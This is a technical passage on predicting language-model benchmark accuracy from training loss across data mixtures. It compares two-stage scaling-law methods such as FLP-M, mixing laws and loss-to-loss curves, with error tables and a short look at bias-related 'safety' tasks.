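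A developer chains the formulas by computing L from C and M and putting it into the link. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained on 138 billion tokens, so M is 20 and C is about 5.7 × 10^21. For RedPajama, the published constants are E = 1.84, a = 212, b = 367 and η = 0.136, which give a predicted loss of about 2.46. With ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715, the link then gives a predicted average error of about 48%.

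For the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the same constants give a loss of 2.54 and an error of about 50%. Because this model is a fifth the size of the larger one, it is predicted to perform slightly worse even though its training used a third more computation.

### Accurate averages and inaccurate single tasks

On RedPajama, the predicted loss was within 0.7% of the actual loss for both of these models. The predicted average error was off by 3.6% for the over-trained model and by 0.05% for the larger one. The table gives the relative errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models on all three corpora. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage. OpenBookQA is not one of the 17 tasks in the average.

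| Task | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on C4 | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-task average | 0.05% | 0.14% | 2.94% |
| OpenBookQA | 8.44% | 16.80% | 1.92% |
| LAMBADA | 14.39% | 15.01% | 16.55% |
| ARC-Easy | 5.21% | 28.96% | 26.06% |
| HellaSwag | 25.73% | 79.58% | 81.96% |

These errors are relative to the model's actual error rate. If a model gets 30% of HellaSwag questions wrong, a forecast that is 82% too high is 55%.

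The 0.05% error is partly luck. The predicted loss was off by 0.7%, or about 0.017, which near a loss of 2.46 changes the predicted error rate by about half a percentage point. The final forecast missed by only 0.02 points, so the link from loss to error rate must have been off by about half a point in the other direction. The 3% errors elsewhere are probably a better guide to the method's accuracy.

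The link also depended heavily on one model. Gadre and colleagues fitted it to the same five models plus a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. This last model accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the computation. When they left it out, the relative error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, which is about five percentage points in absolute terms. The relative error rose from 2.94% to 15.79% on RefinedWeb, but only from 0.14% to 0.42% on C4.

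The loss formula shows why the 1.4-billion-parameter model mattered on RedPajama. The best of the other five models has a predicted loss of about 3.17, far from the target's 2.46. Including the 1.4-billion-parameter model, at about 2.80, halves that gap. Van Adrichem and colleagues had a similar problem when they fitted a link only to small models.

The extra model didn't help with single tasks, though. Eight of the twelve single-task forecasts in the table were better without it. On RefinedWeb, the HellaSwag error fell from 81.96% to 6.52%, while on C4 the OpenBookQA error rose from 16.80% to 96.16%. Such large changes in both directions suggest that six models were too few to fit a reliable curve for one task.

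### What averaging hides

Errors in opposite directions cancel when forecasts are averaged across tasks. If the forecasts for 17 tasks are each typically wrong by eight points, and their errors are independent, the forecast of the average is typically wrong by about two points.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the link to the average, which smooths the data in a similar way. One of the 17 tasks has only 32 questions, so a single answer changes its score by three points but the average by less than 0.2. Another task improves in a sudden step that no exponential can fit, but the average rises by only a seventeenth of that step.

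They also forecast the average over all 46 tasks in their evaluation suite to within 3%. Some of those tasks, such as the math test MathQA, stayed near chance, and a flat score is easy to predict, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The average was predictable even though it included Social IQa, which had a faulty answer key in the software version used for at least some of the experiments (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*).

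Lourie and colleagues then sorted the 46 tasks by how their scores changed with loss. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for the exponential link to fit. The others got worse, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The 39% slightly understates how often two-stage prediction in general can work, since a sigmoid fits the sudden jumps better. But a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate when none of the small models has reached the jump.

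A task's category can also depend on how researchers run the test. CommonsenseQA changed direction in the results of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in another group's experiments, which used a different number of answer choices.

The cancellation is a serious drawback for someone choosing a data mixture. More code might raise coding scores and lower commonsense scores by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to aggregate test sets in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, because clean trends on these sets can hide gaps between the groups they combine.

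Gadre and colleagues found that their forecasts ranked the nine largest models well, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on the 17-task average. But those models differed in size and training length as well as corpus, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would rank mixtures at a single model size.

### When the loss forecast fails

The first stage can fail too if the held-out text is unlike the training text. Gadre and colleagues took models trained on C4, which contains very little code, and tried to forecast their loss on code in 100 programming languages. The errors were often high, especially for the larger and more over-trained models. Forecasts also failed on Penn Treebank, an old collection of news text in which a placeholder replaces rare words.

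C4's English filter removes most German as well as most code, yet the forecasts for German were never off by more than 7.6%. The errors on code therefore don't seem to arise only because small runs can't show how a model will improve on text it hardly ever sees. Gadre and colleagues left it to future work to predict which unfamiliar domains will have inaccurate forecasts. Until someone can, a developer who plans to leave code almost entirely out of a mixture shouldn't rely on this formula for code loss.

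Loss predictions can also be inaccurate on text from the training distribution. For the over-trained RedPajama model, the prediction was off by 0.7% on C4 text but by 15.4% on held-out text from RedPajama itself, where the loss was lower than predicted. Gadre and colleagues suspect near-duplicates, because a model trained on more of a corpus is more likely to have been trained on something close to the test passages.

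### The tasks labeled "safety"

Four of the 46 tasks are labeled "safety". One is BBQ, which, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* page, consists of questions about people from different social groups, asked once with too little context to answer and once with enough. Another, Enterprise PII, tests whether a model can recognize sensitive information. The other two are the female and male versions of WinoGender, which tests for gender bias in how a model works out whom a pronoun refers to.

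None of the four safety tasks is in the 17-task average. To qualify, a task needed at least one 154-million-parameter model to score ten points above chance. Chance is 50% on all four, so no model of that size reached 60%, even after training on 99 billion tokens. Gadre and colleagues plotted all 46 tasks against loss, but they don't discuss the safety tasks in their commentary and published no separate forecast for any of them. The results they describe therefore don't establish that safety scores follow loss. The low scores suggest that any relationship is weak in small models, though larger models may have done better.

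Noise could hide a real trend on WinoGender. Each version has only 60 questions, so a model that guesses will score anywhere from about 37% to 63%. Noise can't explain the result on BBQ, which has 58,492 questions. There, scores on the two kinds of question may move in opposite directions. A better model should make more use of context that settles the answer, but if it has also learned more stereotypes from its training text, it may be more likely to guess when the context doesn't settle it.

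Databricks, which maintains the suite, later tested its benchmarks on five three-billion-parameter models and dropped those it judged poorly behaved, including some on which scores fell with more training. It kept others that were no better than noise at this size, such as MMLU, because it wanted to improve on the abilities they measure. The revised suite covers six areas, not including safety, although Databricks doesn't give poor scaling as the reason. Selecting benchmarks this way makes sense for measuring ability but would be a mistake for behavior, because developers need to know about a bias that stays the same or gets worse as models improve.

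Even a good forecast on these four tasks would not predict refusal or honesty, because the tasks score base models on picking the right one of two answers. The suite's closest test of honesty is probably Misconceptions, a set of 219 questions filed under world knowledge, and it also missed the ten-point threshold.

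## Whether equal loss still means equal accuracy when the training data change

Gadre and colleagues fitted a separate link between loss and downstream score for each of their three corpora. A developer choosing between data mixtures can rarely do this, because fitting a link takes several trained models and most candidate mixtures have none. The developer therefore has to use one link for all the mixtures, which works only if models with the same loss get about the same score even when they were trained on different data. Otherwise, the two-stage prediction can rank mixtures wrongly even when every predicted loss is correct.

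### Sixty-four mixtures at one model size

Liu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a single relationship between loss and benchmark score can hold across many mixtures. They trained 64 models with one billion parameters each on 25 billion tokens, using a different random mixture of Pile domains for each model. Apart from random noise, any difference in loss or score between the models comes from the mixture. The table gives the worst and best scores on some of the 13 benchmarks.

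| Benchmark | Worst model | Best model | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 18.9% | 33.5% | 14.6 |
| HellaSwag | 33.0% | 43.4% | 10.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 44.9% | 52.2% | 7.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 25.8% | 31.2% | 5.4 |
| WinoGrande | 50.3% | 53.2% | 2.9 |
| Social IQa | 32.4% | 33.9% | 1.5 |
| Average of all 13 | 43.7% | 47.9% | 4.2 |

WinoGrande and Social IQa are not useful for comparing these mixtures, because every model scored close to chance on them. The mixture had a very large effect on LAMBADA scores. The worst model's training data was 65% medical papers and grant abstracts and only 3% Pile-CC, the Pile's general web text.

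Liu and colleagues then compared the models' losses on each Pile domain with their benchmark scores. Loss on Pile-CC had the strongest correlation with scores on most tasks, although the researchers had expected Wikipedia loss to be the best guide because many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia. For HellaSwag, the correlation was close to 1.0, so a single mapping from Pile-CC loss to accuracy would have worked for all 64 mixtures.

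They used this finding to choose a mixture, searching for the one with the lowest predicted loss on Pile-CC. The chosen mixture was 87% Pile-CC. A model trained on it averaged 47.3% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for the proportions the Pile's creators picked by hand, and it gained 6.8 points on HellaSwag. A model trained only on Pile-CC averaged 46.8%, so most of the average gain came from using more web text. The hand-picked proportions did 2.6 points better on MultiRC, a reading test.

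Web loss alone doesn't predict accuracy on every task. One model trained on 62% Pile-CC and 1% books from Project Gutenberg scored 43.4% on HellaSwag and 31.7% on LAMBADA. Another, trained on 14% Pile-CC and 15% books, scored 37.0% and 33.0%. Since HellaSwag accuracy follows web loss so closely, the second model must have had a clearly higher web loss, which would predict a lower LAMBADA score, but it scored slightly higher. The books probably helped, because LAMBADA's passages come from novels.

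This evidence also covers a narrow range of tasks. The models scored close to chance on MMLU and solved almost none of the GSM8K math problems, so Liu and colleagues didn't calculate correlations for either. Web loss may predict performance on exams and mathematics much less well than it predicts performance on commonsense tasks.

### Shifted power laws between losses

When a link starts from a domain loss, it combines two relationships. The first connects the domain loss to the task loss, and the second connects the task loss to accuracy. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied the first of these. They trained 88 models on each of six corpora, which ranged from ordinary web pages to pure code, and measured each model's loss on its own corpus, on the other corpora and on the correct answers of benchmarks. For models trained on one corpus, the losses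 fell on a smooth curve:

L_test = K · (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

L_train is the loss on the training corpus, and L_test is the loss on some other text or on benchmark answers. E_train is the lowest loss a model could reach on its training corpus with unlimited size and data, and E_test is this ideal model's loss on the test text. K is a scale factor. The curve is a *shifted* power law because one loss is a power of the other after subtracting a constant from each.

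The exponent κ controls how the curve bends, with κ = 1 giving a straight line. When κ is above 1, each further drop in training loss lowers the test loss by less. This happened when models trained on FineWeb, a web corpus with little or no code, were tested on code, because learning more about English eventually stops helping much with programming. For benchmark answers, κ was often below 1, so the test loss fell faster as the training loss decreased. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that the knowledge needed for these tasks is rare in the corpus and that models learn it late.

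The constant E_test causes trouble for a developer comparing mixtures because it depends on the training corpus. Even with unlimited training on English web pages, a model would predict code worse than one that had trained on code. In an invented example, two corpora both have K = 1.5, κ = 0.9 and E_train = 2.0, but E_test is 2.0 for one and 2.6 for the other. Two models with a training loss of 3.0, one trained on each corpus, would then have task losses of 3.5 and 4.1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge that curves of this kind don't predict how a model will perform after training on a new corpus.

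They also found a version that does carry information between corpora. It pairs models that have the same size and number of training tokens but different training data:

L_B = K · (L_A − E_A)^κ + E_B

L_A is the first model's loss on corpus A, and L_B is the second model's loss on corpus B. Across the six corpora, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. The curves extrapolated well to models trained with 20 times as much computation as any used in the fit. A developer who already has a scaling law for one corpus can use this relationship to derive one for another from as few as eight models. This reduces the computation needed for the first stage of a chain, but the new corpus still needs its own trained models, and the method predicts a loss, not a score.

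### What moves the curves

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe, so they couldn't tell whether the data shift these curves more than other choices do. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared the effects using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained Llama models, which are transformers like most language models, and Mamba models, which instead carry forward a compressed summary of the earlier text. The training corpora were C4, FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value) and the Pile without its copyrighted parts. The largest of these models had about 420 million parameters, and they added public models with up to 20 billion.

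The researchers changed the data, tokenizer, architecture, model size, context length (how much text the model handles at once) or optimizer settings, and fitted a shifted power law before and after each change. They measured every loss on the same held-out texts, whichever corpus a model had trained on, so the curves were comparable. They calculated the size of each shift as the area between the two curves over a range of losses 2 bits per byte wide.

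Changing the data produced an area of 0.22, and no other change produced more than 0.02. Divided by the width of the range, these areas give an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte for data and at most 0.01 for any other change. A gap of 0.11 in task loss would correspond to more than ten points of accuracy near the middle of the link that Bhagia and colleagues fitted between task loss and accuracy on ARC Challenge.

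The table illustrates the problem by comparing three 417-million-parameter Llama models after about eight billion tokens of training. None of them were trained on RefinedWeb, a dataset of general web text.

| Training corpus | Average loss on five held-out corpora | Loss on RefinedWeb | Average task loss on five benchmarks | HellaSwag task loss | MMLU task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.74 | 4.04 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
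| C4 | 3.58 | 3.82 | 4.78 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 3.77 | 4.68 | 3.26 | 4.46 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models have the same average held-out loss, but their average task losses differ by 0.74. The Pile model has the lowest held-out loss of the three, mostly because it predicts the Pile itself so well. A developer who chose the Pile for its low held-out loss would get a much higher task loss than with FineWeb-Edu.

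The figure of 0.74 warrants some caution because about five-sixths of it comes from MMLU, where the loss was erratic. A slightly smaller Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu had an MMLU loss of 3.52, compared with 2.24 for the larger one, although its held-out loss was only 0.09 higher. But at that smaller size, the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models again had equal held-out losses (3.67), and the FineWeb-Edu model again had the lower average task loss (4.36, compared with 4.92 for C4). The Mamba models followed the same pattern.

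The HellaSwag column seems to conflict with the near-perfect correlation that Liu and colleagues found. Of the three models, the C4 model has the highest loss on RefinedWeb but the lowest task loss on HellaSwag. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues mixed the same 17 sources in different proportions, while C4 and FineWeb-Edu contain different selections of web pages. Another is that the web losses in the table differ by only 0.08, so even a small shift between the curves is enough to change the order. If these explanations are right, a link is safer for comparing very different proportions of the same sources than for comparing two ways of filtering web pages.

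Another limit is that the experiments measured task loss, not accuracy. Most also used checkpoints from the middle of a run to stand in for shorter runs. One group of public models fell well off the expected curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect *weight tying*, in which a model uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. Factors other than data may therefore move the curves, though data had by far the largest effect of the factors they varied deliberately. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly.

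### A rule for a fixed corpus

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, generalized these findings into what they call the perplexity–capability correspondence, which holds that models trained on the same corpus have similar abilities if their loss is equal. They tested this on models of 4 to 268 million parameters trained on FineWeb-Edu, with randomly chosen training settings and, in some runs, architectures. On each benchmark the models fell along one curve, although some curves were noisy or changed direction. Researchers can therefore compare model designs by loss alone, even if they can't forecast any score.

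They also conclude that changing the data breaks the correspondence, so small experiments are of limited use for research on data. Their own experiments don't test this, because every model was trained on the same corpus. The conclusion rests on earlier work such as *LLMs on the Line*. It is also too strong for every task, given how well one web loss tracked HellaSwag across 64 mixtures. A developer can reasonably assume the correspondence doesn't hold until a test on the relevant task and sources shows that it does.

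### The choice of held-out text

The text used to measure loss can also change which corpus seems to give better scores at equal loss. Lourie and colleagues showed this with models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on either C4 or RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4 text, both sets of models followed the same curve from loss to HellaSwag accuracy, so one fit would have covered both corpora. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to score far higher at the same loss.

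The two comparisons used the same models and scores but treated different models as equal. Because C4 has so little code, a model trained on it has to be much stronger overall to match the code loss of a RedPajama model, so it does better on an English commonsense test.

On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, RedPajama seemed the better training corpus when they measured loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on code. A link from loss to accuracy fitted to one corpus would therefore have been wrong for the other with either choice of text, but the errors would have been in opposite directions.

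Only a minority of tasks have a smooth link between loss and accuracy, and the link for a given task can differ between research groups' experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared two groups' results on ten shared tasks, using C4 loss for both. MMLU scores rose as loss fell in both groups, but the curves had different shapes and amounts of noise. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a visible trend in one group's results but not in the other's, whose models covered a narrower range of losses. The groups had used different prompts, architectures and, for some tasks, numbers of answer options. A developer who relies on a published link is exposed to all of these differences as well as the difference in data.

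### How often small runs pick the better corpus

A developer choosing between corpora mainly needs to know which one will do better, and a forecast can be several points off and still rank the corpora correctly. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often forecasts do this. They trained 1,050 models, covering 14 sizes from 4 million to one billion parameters, on 25 corpora with three random seeds each. The corpora included web collections with different filters, blends of two collections, and versions of one collection without its code, mathematics or Reddit posts.

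Their measure, *decision accuracy*, is the share of all corpus pairs for which the small runs correctly predict which corpus does better at one billion parameters. Guessing would be right half the time. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and the scores at one billion parameters are averages over ten benchmarks and three seeds.

The simplest method was to train a 150-million-parameter model on each corpus and pick the corpus whose model scored higher. This method chose correctly for about 80% of pairs and used roughly 2% of the computation of the large runs. It made about 60 wrong decisions, though many of these probably mattered little. Decision accuracy counts a mistake between two nearly equal corpora the same as a mistake between a good one and a bad one, and on most tasks, the standard deviation of a large model's accuracy across random seeds was as high as two points for some corpora.

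Liu and colleagues reported a better result, a rank correlation of 97%, but for loss rather than accuracy. That means about 93% of pairs were in the right order if the losses follow a bell curve. The comparison is rough because the corpora and model sizes also differed, but it fits the general pattern that loss is easier to rank than accuracy.

Magnusson and colleagues then tried two-stage prediction on the same problem. For each corpus, they fitted a curve from computation C to loss, L = A/C^α + E, and a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy. They extrapolated both curves to one billion parameters and picked the corpus with the higher predicted accuracy. They tested eight versions that used different combinations of model sizes, and none chose between corpora more accurately than ranking them at a single model size with the same amount of computation.

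A link that shifts between corpora can't be the reason, because each corpus had its own link. More likely, errors in extrapolating the curves were as large as the differences between corpora. The two-stage predictions by Bhagia and colleagues were off by about four points on average, which is too much to separate two corpora whose scores differ by two points, unless the errors are similar for both and cancel. Fitting one link to all the corpora would use far more data and make the link less noisy, but it would be wrong for any corpus whose true link is different. Magnusson and colleagues released all their models and evaluation results, so other researchers can test whether the reduction in noise outweighs that error.

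The difficulty also depended heavily on the task. On ARC-Easy, runs that used 100,000 times less computation than the target models gave useful rankings. On HellaSwag, rankings were no better than guesses until the computation passed a threshold. On BoolQ, only rankings from unfinished runs of the one-billion-parameter target models beat guessing.

### Several domain losses in place of one

One remedy is to give the link more than one loss, by replacing the single loss L in the sigmoid link with a weighted sum of domain losses:

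L = Σ_i w_i L_i

L_i is the loss on domain i, and the weight w_i measures how much that domain matters for the task. For LAMBADA, such a link could put weight on both web pages and books, which might explain why the model trained on more books did better despite its higher web loss.

The same idea could account for part of the gap between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models. Their average losses were equal only because two differences canceled. The C4 model's loss was about 0.5 lower on C4 text, and the FineWeb-Edu model's was about 0.4 lower on FineWeb-Edu text. A link for MMLU that gave extra weight to educational text would predict a higher score for the FineWeb-Edu model, whereas a link based on average loss would predict the same score for both.

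The weights are hard to estimate, though. When a model gets larger, its losses on most domains fall together, so a developer who fits the weights to models of different sizes can't tell which domain was responsible for a better score. Adding more held-out texts doesn't necessarily help. Liu and colleagues measured loss on many websites within C4, and the losses on more than 85% of them correlated very strongly with the loss on Pile-CC. A developer needs models trained on deliberately varied mixtures, and held-out texts whose losses respond differently to those mixtures. FLP-M and CAMEL both use several domain losses. FLP-M forecasts scores across mixtures of general text and code, and CAMEL does so across five data sources for a 55-billion-parameter model.

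### Task loss in place of domain loss

The other remedy is to skip the domain loss and fit the mixing law directly to the task loss. This removes the curve from domain loss to task loss, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues found changes with the training data. The prediction still depends on the curve from task loss to accuracy, which could also shift, since a new mixture can change how a model divides probability among the wrong answers.

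Magnusson and colleagues' results support using the probability of the correct answer when models are small. On five of their ten multiple-choice tasks, ranking small models by that probability, or by the total probability of all the answer options, led to better choices of corpus than ranking them by accuracy. With measures of this kind, it was possible to identify the better corpus more than 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests from small runs that used 0.01% of the target model's computation. Measures that subtract the probability of wrong answers, or divide by it, didn't bring the same benefit at small sizes. Similarly, when Bhagia and colleagues added wrong answers to their task loss, the chain's forecasts got worse.

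In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used the remedy to choose a mixture. Their tool, WebOrganizer, uses small classifiers to sort web pages into 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. For each set of categories, they trained 512 models of 50 million parameters on different mixtures. They then used the regression method of Liu and colleagues to predict the loss on correct answers to MMLU and HellaSwag questions, in bits per byte. They took these questions from outside the benchmarks' test sets to avoid tuning the mixture to the test.

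The two tasks needed very different data. The mixture predicted to be best for MMLU had far more science and technology, along with more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The one for HellaSwag had more pages about home, hobbies and fashion, and many more tutorials. Minimizing one general web loss would have produced the same mixture for both.

Wettig and colleagues then trained one-billion-parameter models on mixtures meant to suit both tasks. Training on the original corpus gave an average of 51.6% over nine benchmarks, and training on a mixture that adjusted both topics and formats gave 54.6%. MMLU rose from 30.3% to 32.7% and HellaSwag from 57.5% to 60.1%. The largest gain, 7.5 points, was on ARC-Easy, which they hadn't targeted. Applying the mixture to data already selected by the FineWeb-Edu quality filter raised the average from 54.2% to 56.2%, although almost none of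 that gain was on MMLU.

These experiments show that task loss is a useful target for choosing a mixture, but they don't test the full chain, because Wettig and colleagues never fitted a link from loss to accuracy or forecast a score. One of their results shows why that link still matters. When they adjusted only the topics and used the mixture with the lowest predicted loss averaged over both tasks, HellaSwag accuracy fell from 57.5% to 56.2%. The mixture may have lowered the average loss while raising HellaSwag's, or it may have lowered HellaSwag's loss without raising its accuracy. Forecasting each task's loss separately would help to tell these cases apart before the large run, provided the developer also had a link that held for the new mixture.

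## FLP-M, a forecast across mixtures of general text and code

Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (2024; journal version 2025), forecast downstream scores across mixtures of general text and code. Meta, Bhagia and colleagues, and Gadre and colleagues forecast scores with the data mixture held fixed, while the mixing laws vary the mixture but predict only loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues, a different group from the Chen and colleagues who tested the exponential law, first built a method for a single mixture, called FLP after its steps from FLOPs to loss to performance. They then extended it to varying mixtures as FLP-M.

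### FLP, the version for a single mixture

The first stage of FLP is a power law in training computation C:

L = (C/C_N)^α

C_N and α are fitted constants, with α negative. L is the average loss on a held-out set of mathematics, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and general web pages. The formula has no constant for irreducible loss, so the predicted loss approaches zero as computation grows. This probably does little harm here because the extrapolation is short. The two target models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, used about 5 and 10 times as much computation as the largest of the small models, whereas Meta extrapolated by a factor of 3,800.

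The link is a straight line:

Score = w_0 + w_1 · L

The constants w_0 and w_1 come from a fit, and w_1 is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

Chen and colleagues trained 12 small models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters. On most benchmarks, a model needed roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOPs to do better than chance, which left only three finished models for fitting the link between loss and benchmark scores. So they saved a checkpoint after every thirtieth of each run, kept those at which the training loss had improved, and then dropped any that scored less than five points above chance. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so thirty of them provide less information than thirty separate models, but they cover the range where scores start to rise.

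For both targets, Chen and colleagues forecast scores on six benchmarks. ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and RACE (reading comprehension) are multiple-choice tests. In TriviaQA (trivia questions), BBH (hard reasoning problems) and HumanEval (programming problems, with 100 attempts allowed at each), the model writes its own answer. The errors were within 5% for the smaller target and 10% for the larger one, which they found to be much better than direct prediction. None of the small models beat chance on MMLU, so Chen and colleagues used checkpoints from the 7-billion-parameter run to forecast the 13-billion-parameter model's score on that test, with an error of 3.5%.

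The 12 small models behind these forecasts used about 8% as much computation as the two targets together, compared with just under 1% for the ladder of Bhagia and colleagues. Most of the 8% went into the 3-billion-parameter model.

Chen and colleagues chose a straight line to link loss to benchmark scores because their plots showed a roughly linear trend on every benchmark. The relationship can't be linear everywhere, because a straight line gives scores below chance for weak models and above 100% for very strong ones. A sigmoid could have produced the same plots, because its middle section is almost straight. They had dropped the checkpoints near chance and had no model near the ceiling, so the remaining points would fall in that section.

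They did test a sigmoid as part of Meta's full method, which starts from task loss, but its forecasts were less accurate than FLP's. They attributed this to having far fewer data points than Meta, which could use its Llama 2 models. Because the test changed both the loss and the curve, it doesn't show which change made the forecasts worse. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Apple's researchers used the same loss with both curves and found similar average errors, 4.4 percentage points with a line and 4.7 with a sigmoid.

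### Why average loss is a poor guide to mixtures

FLP predicts benchmark scores from one average loss, which can hide differences between models trained on different mixtures. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.50 on general text and 1.10 on code, and a second model, trained on less code, has losses of 2.40 and 1.20. Both average 1.80, so any prediction based only on the average gives the two models the same score as each other on every benchmark, although the first should be better at programming and the second at reading.

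*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) compares three configurations for the second stage of a large pretraining run. Each successive configuration reached a lower final training loss but did worse on downstream tasks. The report suggests that the data for this stage may not have matched the tasks. Only about 10% of it was code, so a model could lower its average loss while getting worse at programming.

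*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) shows how much information an average loss over tokens can leave out. It uses a small language model to weight each token of the held-out text by its importance to a given task, then fits a sigmoid to the weighted loss. The table converts the published squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Task | Weighted loss | Average loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
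| MMLU | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| BBH | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 27 | 31 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 6 | 18 |

The average did well only on HellaSwag, whose scores closely followed a single web loss in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Task loss did worst throughout, so the trouble Chen and colleagues had with Meta's recipe may not have been specific to their data.

### A formula for each domain loss

FLP-M replaces the average with five domain losses, one for each kind of text in the held-out set. The formula for domain i uses the computation spent on general text, C_G, and on code, C_C:

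L_i = ((C_G + C_C)/C_T)^α · (C_G/K_G)^β · (C_C/K_C)^γ

The exponents α, β and γ differ between domains. So do the scale constants C_T, K_G and K_C, but these merge into a single factor, which leaves four constants per domain. If C is the total computation and r is the share of code, then C_C = rC and C_G = (1 − r)C, and the formula becomes

L_i = K · C^(α+β+γ) · (1 − r)^β · r^γ

In this form it is a mixing law with a term for scale. As an invented example, suppose the exponents for code loss are α = −0.02, β = −0.01 and γ = −0.04. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.07, a fall of 15%. Raising the code share from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies the loss by (0.7/0.9)^−0.01 · 3^−0.04, or 0.959, a fall of 4%.

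Because r and C appear in separate factors, that 4% is the same at every budget, and so is the share of code that minimizes any one domain loss. The best share for a benchmark can still change with the budget, since the score depends on several losses that fall at different rates.

*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) provides evidence against such a clean separation. It fits separate curves to models trained on different mixtures and reports that the exponent for training data, measured on HumanEval, drops from 0.45 to 0.18 when the corpus contains no code. With an exponent of 0.45, ten times as much data cuts the part of the loss that depends on data to 35% of its former size, compared with 66% for an exponent of 0.18. But this compares some code with none, and the exponent may change much less between code shares of 10% and 50%.

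The effect of a mixture can also depend on the number of tokens per parameter, which the formula leaves out. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), adding ordinary text to a code corpus lowered the loss on code below about 40 tokens per parameter. As the ratio rose to 78.5 and then to 336, training on code alone became better. Chen and colleagues trained all their FLP-M models at roughly 180 tokens per parameter, so their fitted constants may not apply at very different ratios.

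If γ is negative, the formula breaks down at a code share of zero because r^γ is infinite. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws in the share for this reason. Runs without code need some workaround, such as replacing zero with a tiny positive number.

Chen and colleagues compared four formulas for the first stage. The errors are averages over all domains and model sizes.

| What the formula takes into account | Average relative error in loss |
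|---|---|
| Total computation only | 2.9% |
| General text and code, as two separate factors | 2.6% |
| A weighted sum of the two, raised to a power | 1.7% |
| Total computation and both separate factors (FLP-M) | 1.4% |

The formula that uses only total computation ignores the mixture and did badly, especially on code. FLP-M's formula kept the error within 2.5% on most domains. The weighted sum came close, and it has the advantage of staying finite when there is no code. But it can't represent a domain whose best mixture contains both sources, because in a weighted sum one source always counts for more per FLOP than the other. The more complex formulas sometimes predicted the average loss less accurately than the formula that uses only total computation.

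### From five losses to one score

The link in FLP-M is a very small neural network. It forms three different weighted sums of the five losses, adds a constant to each, replaces any negative result with zero, and combines the three results into a score:

Score = v_0 + Σ_h v_h · max(0, b_h + Σ_i u_hi L_i)

Here h runs from 1 to 3 and i from 1 to 5, so each benchmark has 22 constants to fit. The zeros let the curve bend, so a weighted sum might, for example, contribute nothing until the code loss is low enough and then raise the score steadily.

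To test the link from loss to downstream scores separately, Chen and colleagues gave several versions the actual losses of the target models. Predictions from computation alone were very inaccurate, those from average loss were better, and those from domain losses were better still. The table compares the network with a linear formula in the five losses and with a formula that GPT-4o found through an automated search.

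| Benchmark | Network | Linear formula | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 9.1% | 4.3% | 14.5% |
| ARC Challenge | 8.6% | 11.8% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.4% | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| HellaSwag | 1.3% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| RACE | 3.4% | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| HumanEval | 14.3% | 12.0% | 18.6% |

The neural network had lower error than the linear formula on four of the six benchmarks and a lower average error, 6.2% against 7.1%. The lower average is due entirely to TriviaQA, since on the other five benchmarks the linear formula averaged 6.9% and the network 7.3%. The evidence for using domain losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using a neural network, and a developer with few small runs could reasonably start with the linear formula.

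### The test on larger models

Chen and colleagues took general text from DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and code from The Stack v2, which covers more than 600 programming and markup languages. They trained models of six sizes, from 120 million to one billion parameters, at code shares of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, plus one 3-billion-parameter model at a share of 0.3. The targets were 3-billion-parameter models at the other five shares and a 7-billion-parameter model at 0.3. Together, the small runs used about 40% as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter target.

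On most benchmarks, FLP-M's forecasts were within 10% of the actual scores and better than those of FLP, which used the average loss. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the decision. For a model that scores 40% on HellaSwag, a 10% error is four points, while the best and worst of the 64 mixtures that Liu and colleagues tested differed by about ten points. A four-point error could easily reverse the order of two similar mixtures.

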